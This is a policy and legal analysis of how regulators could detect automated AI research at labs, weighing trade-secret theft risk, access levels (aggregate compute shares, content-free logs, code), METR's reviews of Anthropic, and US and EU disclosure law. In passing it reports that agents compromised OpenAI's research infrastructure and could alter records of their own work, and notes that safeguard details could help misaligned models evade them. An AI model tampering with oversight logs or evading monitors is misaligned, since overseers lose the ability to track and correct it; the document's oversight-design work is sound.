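Filings from several companies are also more useful to a thief than a filing from one. If three laboratories independently report abandoning the same approach, a rival who sees the filings can drop it with confidence. If one laboratory reports success where the others failed, the rival knows whose method to copy. Companies also write filings for outsiders to understand, which saves a thief from having to piece together chat messages and code.

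Putting the files in one place also makes a simultaneous loss far more likely. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of losing their methods in a given year. The chance that all five do so in the same year is about one in 3.2 million. If a regulator holds all five sets of files and has the same 5% chance of losing them, the chance rises to one in twenty. This matters most to a government worried about a foreign state catching up with the whole industry. A single company cares more about its own secrets, and losing them may even harm it less if its rivals lose theirs at the same time.

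### How much risk a filing adds

The figures in this calculation are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Let *p* be the chance that a thief gets Calder's methods from Calder in a given year, and *q* the chance that a thief gets them from a regulator that holds a full copy. If the two risks are independent, the methods stay secret with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Disclosure therefore raises the yearly risk of theft by *q*(1 − *p*), the chance that a thief gets the methods from the regulator but not from Calder.

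If Calder has weak security and a 30% risk of theft, and the regulator's risk is 5%, disclosure adds 3.5 points, raising the total risk from 30% to 33.5%. If Calder has tightened its security and its risk is also 5%, disclosure adds 4.75 points, nearly doubling the total from 5% to 9.75%.

The two results are close in percentage points because disclosure can never add more than the regulator's own 5% risk. The gap between them widens if the same yearly risks persist for five years.

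| Chance of at least one leak | Leaky Calder (30% a year) | Secure Calder (5% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| One year, no disclosure | 30% | 5% |
| One year, full copy with the regulator | 33.5% | 9.75% |
| Five years, no disclosure | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Five years, full copy with the regulator | 87.0% | 40.1% |

Over five years, disclosure raises the chance of theft by about 4 percentage points for the leaky company and 17.5 for the secure one. A leaky company will probably lose its methods whatever it tells the regulator, but the regulator may be a secure company's most likely source of a leak.

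Leaks at Calder and at the regulator may not be independent, and this could make disclosure either less or more risky. If both use the same vulnerable product, as many organisations use Ivanti's, one flaw could expose both. Many of the regulator's leaks would then come in years when Calder leaked anyway, so disclosure would add less risk. Disclosure would add more risk if a spy agency gave up on Calder and turned to the regulator. If this raises the regulator's risk to 20%, the secure Calder's total becomes 24%, and much of its security spending is wasted. To prevent this, the regulator would need to meet roughly the same security level on RAND's scale as the laboratories whose methods it holds. The risk also grows with the number of recipients. If a secure Calder files full copies with three agencies, each with a 5% risk, its total is 18.5%.

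All these figures assume that the regulator holds a full copy of Calder's methods. Suppose instead that the filing contains only a tenth of their value, while a leak from Calder itself would lose all of it. Without disclosure, the secure Calder expects to lose 5% of the methods' value in one year. A full copy would add 4.75 percentage points to that expected loss, while the smaller filing would add about 0.5. Cutting the filing's value to a tenth cuts the added loss to a tenth, however good or bad the regulator's security is.

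Toner argues that the information governments most need overlaps little with trade secrets. Her list includes test results, the goals developers train models to pursue, the reasoning behind their safety judgements, and data on internal use and progress towards automating research. Her argument seems right for totals, such as the share of experiments that agents launched, but is less convincing for records such as Calder's agent log, which contain both trade secrets and information governments need.

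Laboratories protect some secrets better than others. Past job moves, copied files and intrusions suggest that research methods already leak fairly easily, so describing them in a filing adds comparatively little to a risk that is already high. Model weights are easier to secure, and a careful company might reduce its yearly risk of having them stolen to a few per cent. Giving a regulator a copy of the weights, which the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand, could easily double that risk.

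## How much must a regulator know to detect automated AI research?

A filing with a tenth of a laboratory's methods adds about a tenth as much expected loss as a full copy, so a regulator has good reason to ask only for what it needs to enforce a given rule. A few honestly reported totals are enough for a duty to report progress, but a ban on AI systems building their successors requires evidence about particular projects, which a company might want to hide.

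Suppose a law sets two rules for Calder. Its agents may use at most 20% of research compute on experiments they devise themselves, and a person must approve every change to the next large training run. The table lists five levels of access, each adding to the one above it.

| What the regulator sees | What it can detect | What stays hidden | Cost of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published material | Faster improvement in released models | Unreleased models, and the cause of the improvement | None |
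| Aggregate figures | A breach that appears in the company's own totals | Anything the company leaves out of them | Low: how far Calder has automated, and some of its priorities |
| Logs without content | Long chains of work with no human instruction, and hasty approvals | What the work was for | Moderate: size and timing of training runs |
| Code and experiment records | Most false labels, and agents' ideas that people claim as their own | Conversations, and work outside company systems | High: which ideas work, and many of the methods |
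| Complete methods | Whether a change mattered as little as Calder claimed | Who had the idea, if the records don't show it | Very high: most of Calder's lead |

### What outsiders can already work out

Developers publish test scores and system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must also give investors a document describing its business and risks. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic used this document to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

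Published results mostly provide evidence about the speed of AI progress. Epoch AI found faster progress on three public measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speedup on a test without outside tools, but it had too little earlier data to be confident. Scores also become less useful once models get nearly everything right. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had reached that point.

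Published evidence also arrives late. Anthropic's August document covered events only up to 15 July, which Mowshowitz considered a long gap at the current pace (*Anthropic Risk Report*). After METR's assessment, Mowshowitz wrote that the released models alone could support the view that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old rate. Including the internal models ruled that view out, and including the newest one raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

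Pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish, measures results more directly. A sudden improvement would show outsiders that something had changed at a laboratory, but it could come from agents' ideas, people's ideas or many more chips. A company with something to hide could also withhold the figures.

A rule about automated research has to separate these causes. In the model of labour and experiment compute that Tadepalli used, a laboratory that doubles its rate of progress without using more experiment compute must be getting about 3.5 times as much work from its people and agents together (2^(1/0.55), where 0.55 is the exponent on labour). If it has also tripled its experiment compute, they need to do only about 1.4 times as much. For the same doubling, METR guessed that AI's share of the acceleration was 80%, while Tadepalli put it below half after accounting for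 the growth in Anthropic's experiment compute.

METR (2026) had tried a similar inference in July from one published figure, an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. If researchers spend a share β of their time on coding, and AI speeds up nothing else, their output rises by a factor of 8^β. That factor is about 1.9 if β is 30%, 2.8 if it is 50%, and 4.3 if it is 70%, so the answer depends heavily on a number that the company could simply report. The calculation also assumes that eight times as much code is eight times as useful.

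### Totals that an examiner can check

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have developers report regularly and confidentially on automated research, using figures that an examiner can audit. The main figure would be the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researcher time their agents' work is worth, would only supplement it.

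Compute is preferable to staff estimates as a measure because an examiner can check processor hours against machine records but has no such check on an employee's impression. In one survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, an early version of the model. Redwood Research objected in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic had not explained what the question was or how long people spent on it.

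*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefit of each category of possible disclosure against its harm. The categories below are the most relevant to automated research.

| Disclosure | Benefit | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of internal model use that goes to internal models | Shows how fast research is becoming automated | Reveals research strategy, and may push rivals to speed up | General summaries, with details in private reports |
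| How internal models relate to public ones | Suggests what safety training they had | May reveal a new training run long before release | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay |
| Which tasks agents do, and how long they run unsteered | Shows how large an accident could be | Reveals workflows and new uses | Publish broad categories and give trusted outsiders the rest |
| Share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Shows how much people oversee the next model | Invites criticism from regulators and the public | Limit the public version, though a regulator may still object |
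| Safeguards, and how the company tested them | Lets outsiders find weaknesses | Helps attackers or misaligned models evade them | Redact, and transfer the details securely |

The risk of disclosing the review figure in the fourth row is embarrassment, which is no reason to keep it from a regulator. Charnock and colleagues include it among four disclosures they would put first because these offer a lot of information at little risk. The other three are the behaviour a company watches for and how it would respond, the gap between its internal and public models, and its safeguards. Only the review figure directly measures human control over research. The compute share, which Calder's regulator would need to enforce the 20% cap, isn't one of the four because it is more sensitive. But ARI would collect it confidentially, and Charnock and colleagues also accept private reporting for detailed compute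 figures, so the two proposals are compatible.

A review rate can be misleading, though. Suppose Calder's 300 researchers each spend two hours a day checking agents' work, and the agents produce 2,000 changes a day, so each change gets 18 minutes. If the agents start producing 20,000 changes a day, each gets less than two minutes, but Calder can report a review rate of 100% in both cases. ARI therefore wants filings to cover whether review is meaningful. Its conditions for meaningful review include that people can and do step in before an agent's output enters wider research, and that the volume and speed of the work leave them time to assess each action.

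Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders will struggle to verify such reports, but they think companies have weak incentives to mislead because a written record could count against them later. That is plausible for a duty to report but less plausible for a cap, since a company that has reached 25% could keep its agents working by reporting 19%.

### Logs without content

A log without content could record, for each job at Calder, the account or agent that launched it, the time, the number of processors, the earlier job that led to it and the time of the last human instruction. An inspector would see no code, prompts or results.

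For Calder's data-ordering project, such a log would still show one instruction on Monday, 40 training runs that an agent launched over two nights, and a second agent's job that used their output. On Wednesday it would show a person opening a summary, approving a change to the Calder-7 code and closing the summary after ten minutes. The inspector could count the runs towards the cap and confirm that a person had approved the change, but couldn't tell from the log whether the agent had found a minor adjustment or an important idea.

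An inspector can also use logs to check the totals. Suppose Calder has 100,000 chips and its logs account for 90% of the hours those chips could have run. If repairs and idle time normally take up 5%, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running day and night, and Calder would have to explain it. The check fails if Calder rents chips that the inspector doesn't know about.

A thief who stole the logs would learn the size and timing of Calder's next large run. They could also guess when a project had succeeded, because larger runs would follow small ones, but they would not know what the project was. Most companies could tolerate this loss, which would be closer to leaking a budget than an invention.

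Calder would also have to store the logs on a system its agents can't write to. In July agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, so a regulator can't assume that an agent is unable to alter the record of its own work.

### Code, experiments and complete methods

An inspector who opens a project's files can answer many of the questions that logs leave open. The inspector could read Monday's instruction and the agent's proposal, and check whether a job that Calder called a test was really training a new model. If the team leader claimed the new data order as their own idea, the agent's entry from 2:14 on Tuesday morning would be evidence against that claim. But someone could still say they had suggested the idea aloud, and there would be no record to disprove it.

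The files are also where a leak becomes expensive, because the code for a successful idea is often the idea itself.

Complete methods are everything a capable outsider would need to reproduce Calder-7, including the full training code, the data mix and the engineers' explanations of how to make them work together. They add almost nothing to the evidence of who did the research. For example, an inspector can learn why harder material should come earlier in training without learning who had the idea.

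The one exception would be a law that let agents make minor changes but reserved major ones for people. If Calder claimed that the new order saved 1% of compute when it really saved 9%, the inspector might have to rerun the comparison to find out. Even then, the inspector would need only that one method.

### What METR needed to see

Toner argues that the information governments most need overlaps little with trade secrets. This implies that detecting automated AI research requires data about the research process but seldom the technical recipes. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best available test of this implication.

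METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of its report, some results from its monitoring for faster progress, the questions from a staff survey, and examples of mistakes the model made. During an earlier review, METR had received five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

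Anthropic relied mainly on the survey, because its models had already reached the ceiling on most of its tests of autonomy. It asked sixteen employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR rated the small sample a minor issue and was more worried about the answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all sixteen people could have put the chance at 40% and still chosen it. A larger sample would not have fixed this. METR, which has run randomised trials of how AI affects developers' productivity, also doubted that staff could judge such things accurately.

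Five of the sixteen participants had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

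The private evidence moved METR towards thinking the risk was low, but METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. A regulator assessing an unreleased model wouldn't have those months of public use. It could still ask for the survey questions, which exposed the weakest part of Anthropic's case and would be worthless to a thief.

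In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 with less access. It relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, and had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. It called the result preliminary.

The November assessment went much deeper. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks and saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for training in each domain, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR described this as mostly data about the process, yet Anthropic redacted most of the important evidence because it could help rivals. Process data is therefore harder to separate from recipes than Toner's argument requires. A chart of the resources used and the gains made at each stage of training wouldn't describe a method, but it could help a rival decide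 where to look for one.

This time the private evidence changed the verdict, and METR judged it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold. But even this much access didn't produce a precise number. METR's estimate of 1.9 on Anthropic's capability index had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny. A legal threshold of two would fall inside both ranges. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to read it.

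Anthropic had invited METR in, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The reviews therefore support Toner's claim when the company cooperates and the rule concerns the pace of research. Detecting a forbidden project that a company was hiding would be much harder, and METR wasn't looking for one.

### Opening 24 files instead of 1,000

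An inspector could use the logs to decide which projects to examine more closely. Suppose Calder runs 1,000 research projects in a year, and five are forbidden. The inspector applies a test to the logs, perhaps flagging any project in which agents launched most of the jobs and nobody intervened for days. Suppose, for illustration, that the test catches 80% of the forbidden projects and wrongly flags 2% of the permitted ones.

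The test flags four of the five forbidden projects and about 20 of the 995 permitted ones, so the inspector opens about 24 files instead of 1,000 and misses one violation. Suppose all files are equally valuable and the regulator keeps copies with a 5% yearly risk of theft. If Calder itself is secure, copies of the 24 files would add about 0.1 percentage points to its expected loss of its methods, compared with 4.75 for copies of all 1,000. But the flagged projects may be more valuable than the rest, because companies give agents more compute when the work is going well. If each flagged file were worth ten times as much as an ordinary one, the 24 would contain about a fifth of the total value, and the added loss would be nearly one percentage point.

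The test works better if the inspector only needs to know whether Calder is breaking the law at all. If Calder has five forbidden projects and the errors are independent, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 3,000. If it has only one, the chance of missing it is 1 in 5, and a company with one very good secret project may be the case that worries a regulator most.

Calder could also learn what triggers the test. If it disguised its forbidden projects well enough to cut the catch rate to 20%, the test would flag only one of them, along with the same 20 permitted ones. The inspector would open 21 files instead of 24 and might notice nothing wrong. It would help to also open 100 unflagged files at random each year. The chance of opening at least one of the four hidden projects would be about 35% in a given year, and about 88% over five years if Calder kept this up. The inspector would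 still be reading only about 12% of the files each year.

The most fragile assumption is that the test wrongly flags 2% of permitted projects. This holds only if permitted projects rarely look like forbidden ones, which becomes less likely as agents take over ordinary research. If the test wrongly flagged 30% of permitted projects, the inspector would have to open about 300 files to find the same four violations.

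### Relabelled work, and the line between help and autonomy

Calder labels its own projects, so it could describe a search for better training methods as safety research. A regulator might not be able to tell from the logs, because a study of whether models hide their goals also involves training many small models and comparing them. Calder could also split one large project into ten small ones, each too short to be flagged, or run its agents on a public model if the law covered only unreleased ones. Charnock and colleagues avoid that last gap by defining internal deployment by the task, so a model counts if it does sensitive research inside the company, even if customers can use it too.

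An inspector who opened the right files would expose many of these tricks. False labels also work only if people go along with them. ARI's blueprint would protect employees who report violations and let their reports trigger an examination, which might find a disguised project sooner than any test of the logs.

Even with access to every file, an inspector would have to decide what counts as autonomous. Calder's team leader told an agent to look for ways to train models with less compute, and the agent did the rest. An inspector could classify this as a person's project done with an unusually capable assistant, or as an agent's project with a person nominally in charge. Published figures don't settle the matter. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, but that doesn't show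 who decided what the code should do.

In its May review, METR gave a reason not to exempt work under human direction. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose only the overall direction. Anthropic had considered only full automation in its argument, and METR rated the omission a significant issue.

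A legislature could instead define autonomy by how long agents run without human steering, which Charnock and colleagues propose disclosing. But if the limit were 24 hours, a Calder researcher could type "continue" every morning, and the logs would show daily human instructions. An inspector would have to read the prompts to see how little those instructions contained. Another option is to count all the compute in jobs that agents launch, whoever had the idea. Calder would then use up part of its 20% on routine debugging and repeated tests, and could fairly complain, but an inspector could enforce the rule from logs alone, without reading the agents' proposals.

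## What does the law protect once a company hands over its secrets?

When an inspector copies one of Calder's files, the copy becomes a government record. In the United States, a criminal statute restricts disclosure by the officials who hold it, and public-records law governs requests to see it. If the government publishes the file, the Constitution may require it to pay Calder.

### What officials may reveal

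The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the federal criminal code, makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to reveal confidential business information learned on the job. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The Act covers trade secrets, processes and much ordinary business data, but it punishes only disclosures "not authorized by law", so it doesn't apply when another law permits the disclosure.

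The Supreme Court interpreted that phrase in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). As a government contractor, Chrysler had to file reports about its hiring of women and minorities, and it sued when an agency planned to give some of them to outsiders. The Court decided that a company can't sue under the Act itself, but can ask a judge to review an agency's decision to release its information. It also held that an agency's own regulation authorises disclosure only if Congress gave the agency power to make such a rule. A regulator holding Calder's training code therefore couldn't post it online just by issuing a regulation that allowed it. The regulator would need power from Congress, which could grant it in one sentence of the law that requires the filing.

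### What the public can request

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. Exemption 4 allows the agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. For more than forty years, most courts usually required an agency to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm before withholding information it had compelled a company to hand over.

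*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) ended that test. The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop took in from food stamps. Lower courts ordered the release because they expected little effect on competition, but the Supreme Court reversed. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether information could qualify without that assurance.

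The change matters most for facts that are more embarrassing than valuable. Suppose Calder tells a regulator that experts review only 3% of the changes to its training code. A rival could do little with that figure, so a journalist might have obtained it under the old test. Now Calder mainly has to show that it keeps the figure private and that the regulator promised to keep it private too. The journalist could still cite a 2016 amendment, which lets agencies withhold a record only if they foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects or if another law forbids release. Courts have disagreed about how much this adds to the test for business information.

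Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold records but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act usually does require it, because courts treat the two laws as covering roughly the same information. If the journalist requests Calder's filing, a 1987 executive order generally requires the agency to notify Calder and consider its objections. If the agency decides to release the filing, Calder can ask a court to stop it. If the agency withholds the filing, the journalist can sue, and a judge can read it in private.

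Neither statute binds state governments. State officials who receive developers' confidential summaries are subject to state public-records laws and the secrecy rules in the AI laws.

### When the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling them, and its applications contained formulas and costly test data on health, safety and the environment. It sued over the EPA's power to publish the data and use them to judge rivals' applications.

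The outcome of Monsanto's case depended on what the law had promised when the company filed each set of data, according to *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), a later appeals-court ruling on drug prices.

| When Monsanto filed | Rule on secrecy at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | None | No, because Monsanto had no promise to rely on |
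| 1972 to 1978 | The EPA could not publish data that a company had marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 1978 | The EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data | No, because Monsanto knew the terms when it filed |

When the government promises a company confidentiality, the Constitution protects the company's expectation of it, and the government may owe compensation if it breaks the promise. The Court did not treat the Trade Secrets Act as such a promise, calling it "not a guarantee of confidentiality".

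A taking is lawful if the government pays for it. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) contrasts *Monsanto*, where the Supreme Court approved a system that sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration, with *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), where an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts tobacco-ingredient disclosure law that offered companies no compensation. Musser advises legislators to build a claims process into AI disclosure laws so that courts have less reason to strike them down. An arbitrator would struggle to price Calder's methods, though, because estimates of the industry's yearly efficiency gain range from threefold to sixfold.

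The drug-price ruling extended the reasoning about Monsanto's post-1978 data. Oregon requires drug makers to explain large price increases, and the state may publish even their trade secrets if the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the industry's claim that every such publication would be a taking. Judges Koh and Bea agreed that the companies could not reasonably expect absolute secrecy in Oregon, where the law had long contained a public-interest exception. The majority added that a drug maker unwilling to risk its secrets could stop selling in the state, much as Monsanto could have sold its pesticides only abroad.

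Regulators of internal AI research would find that argument harder to make. Monsanto gave up its data in exchange for permission to sell a product, and Calder isn't asking to sell Calder-6. Unless a law required a licence to train or run such a model, Calder would get nothing in return for its records. The Ninth Circuit also relied on more than a century of drug regulation, while frontier AI has been regulated for only a few years. PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' association, has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether companies in highly regulated industries lack protected expectations altogether. In June the Court asked for the federal government's views, which it does in about a dozen cases a term, usually when it is seriously considering a case, as Morgan (2026) explains in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*.

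### xAI's case against California

The first big test for AI is xAI's lawsuit over California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources, its size, and whether the developer cleaned it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released since 2022. It contains no exception for trade secrets (Hattingh 2026, *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). xAI sued three days before the law took effect and posted a short summary the next day.

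xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the sources, sizes and cleaning methods of its datasets are trade secrets, so compulsory publication would destroy its property outright. As a fallback, xAI relies on the test courts use for regulations that reduce the value of property, which weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. It began investing in its data in early 2023, and nobody introduced the bill until January 2024. It also complains that the law gives companies no way to mark anything as confidential, compels them to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

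On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not identified any. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal faulting xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but an injunction requires that success be likely.

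Hattingh replies to xAI that a company can state that it filters its data without explaining how, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries. Hattingh also doubts that a company founded in 2023 could have expected a new industry to stay unregulated. California's case is weakest on the law's reach back to 2022, because a company can leave a market but can't undo past sales.

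xAI told the appeals court that rivals could learn which data to gather even from an incomplete list of its sources. That could be true of an unusual source. It's hard to believe of categories as broad as "public internet data", one of those xAI has published itself. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. The duty to publish remains in force meanwhile.

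The speech claim could do more damage to other laws than the property claim. A broad ruling for xAI could threaten the safety disclosures that California, New York and Illinois require, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, though opponents of the suit think xAI will probably lose.

### Why a confidential filing is easier to defend

Publication ends a trade secret, because anyone may then use the information. A confidential filing preserves the secret as long as its recipients must protect it, so the company loses little that it could claim as property. Hattingh concedes that disclosure to regulators alone might serve part of the public interest behind AB 2013. Bernal reasoned that a law requiring a company to speak directly to the public faces the strictest free-speech test unless the speech is commercial, and he distinguished such laws from requirements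 to report to the government.

Federal trade-secret law makes a similar distinction for employees. Since 2016, a person has been immune from liability for giving a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity would cover a Calder engineer who showed a regulator the log of a forbidden project, but not one who posted it online.

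A regulator has to choose its promises carefully. Under *Argus Leader*, an assurance of privacy strengthens the case for refusing a journalist's request. But under *Monsanto* it also creates a protected expectation, so a regulator that promised complete secrecy might have to pay Calder before publishing details of a dangerous project. Musser suggests making clear in advance whether and when the government may publish. A law could promise confidentiality except where public safety requires disclosure, and companies would then file on those terms. Some scholars object that the government may not make a company give up its property as a condition of a licence, and the courts have not settled the point for AI.

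### The European rule, and excessive claims of secrecy

Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary to assess risk and use their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it. Such a deletion rule would have limited what the intruder at CISA could reach.

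A company cannot refuse the regulator by citing confidentiality under Article 78. The Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and, if these are not enough, evaluate a model itself, with access to source code if necessary. Article 78 governs how the Commission then handles the material. It also preserves exceptions from the EU's trade-secrets directive for journalism and for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

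Critics complain that companies call information secret when they would rather not share it. Musser points out that AI companies have used trade secrecy to block scrutiny of algorithms that influence decisions about criminal defendants. Oregon's experience suggests how many claims a regulator might face. By May 2020 drug makers had asserted 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports, and by the end of 2023 the total had passed 10,500. Oregon had not published any of them, though its lawyer conceded that the lawsuit might have influenced this. The totals don't show how many claims were justified, but a small agency could examine only a fraction of them. Article 78 also sets no penalty for marking too much as secret.

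The EU's highest court partly answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a data-protection case. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check, and the credit firm argued that explaining the result would expose trade secrets. The court held that a firm making this argument must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. Under a similar rule for AI research, Calder could argue for a redaction, but the regulator or a court would make the final decision.

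### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements can restrict what a regulator demands from foreign companies. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement forbids each country to require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using software owned by someone from another member country. Regulators and courts may still demand the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The corresponding clause in the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, covers only mass-market software.

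These clauses wouldn't stop the United States from inspecting an American developer. But a Canadian developer could object if it had to file all its training code every quarter to use its software in the United States, since a standing duty is hard to describe as a specific investigation. It would have much less basis to refuse to file compute totals or logs without content, because these contain no source code. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for source-code clauses in talks at the World Trade Organization, partly to leave itself room to regulate technology companies.

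### What remains exposed

The Trade Secrets Act punishes officials who reveal secrets but gives a company no remedy if hackers steal them. If an agency publishes them by accident, the company may be able to claim damages. After the Food and Drug Administration put a drug maker's confidential manufacturing details on its website, a federal appeals court ruled in *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005) that the company could sue. But damages wouldn't restore secrecy, and if rivals used the method quietly, the company might never find out how much it had lost.

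Agencies can also share a filing lawfully. Exemption 4 covers requests from the public, so it doesn't prevent one federal agency from passing records to another. When an agency shares information it collected from companies, federal law generally extends the penalties for unlawful disclosure to the recipient's staff. But the recipient's computers may be less secure, and each copy adds to the risk of theft. Article 78 also allows the EU to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it adequately.

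Secrets could also become public through Congress. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold records from Congress, and a committee can subpoena a filing from the agency or the company. The Constitution protects members from prosecution or lawsuits for what they reveal in official proceedings, so Calder would depend on the committee's discretion.

Private litigants can use subpoenas too, because American law recognises no absolute privilege for trade secrets. A judge can restrict the material to the other side's lawyers and experts, as judges have done with OpenAI's training data. Even then, more people see the material and more copies exist. If a party files it under seal, it may end up in the federal courts' electronic system, which attackers have breached.

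Officials who leave for a rival are the hardest case. Federal ethics law mainly restricts former officials from lobbying their old agencies and doesn't generally bar them from working for the companies they regulated. The Trade Secrets Act applies to a person "being an officer or employee", so it may not cover someone who talks after leaving. Calder could sue a former examiner who used its secrets in breach of a duty of confidence, but it would need proof, and xAI failed to produce that against OpenAI even though it named an engineer. An examiner who had read about Calder's data ordering could pass it on just by suggesting, in a meeting at the new employer, that the team try showing its model the harder material first.

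## How do confidential reports to government work today?

An examiner who moves to a rival can take only what the laboratories have disclosed, and so far governments have asked for very little. California has required confidential reports about the internal use of AI since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will start in January 2027. The European Union collects reports from companies that have signed its code of practice. Most of these reports would be of little use to a rival, but a regulator wouldn't learn much about automated research from them either.

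### California's quarterly summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places most of its duties on large frontier developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Every three months, each must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. A company can set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the company tells the office in writing. SB 53 sets no minimum length for a summary and does not list any facts or figures it must contain.

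An earlier draft would have made companies publish their assessments of internal models. Amendments replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

Companies file the summaries through a web portal that also takes incident reports from the public, according to Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Intruders got into the SEC and CISA through similar online tools. Cal OES must protect the summaries from unauthorised access and show them only to staff with a specific need to know. The state's public-records law doesn't apply to the summaries.

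SB 53 lets the state share reports of safety incidents with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets. It does not expressly allow this for the summaries. The office must also produce an annual report of anonymised totals, first due on 1 January 2027, covering only incidents. Even legislators may therefore never learn what the summaries contain.

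SB 53 has a separate rule for documents that companies publish, such as safety frameworks, which set out how they manage catastrophic risk, and reports on new models. A company may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. But SB 53 does not explicitly give any official the right to read that text. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for the law's fines, could presumably demand it after filing a lawsuit.

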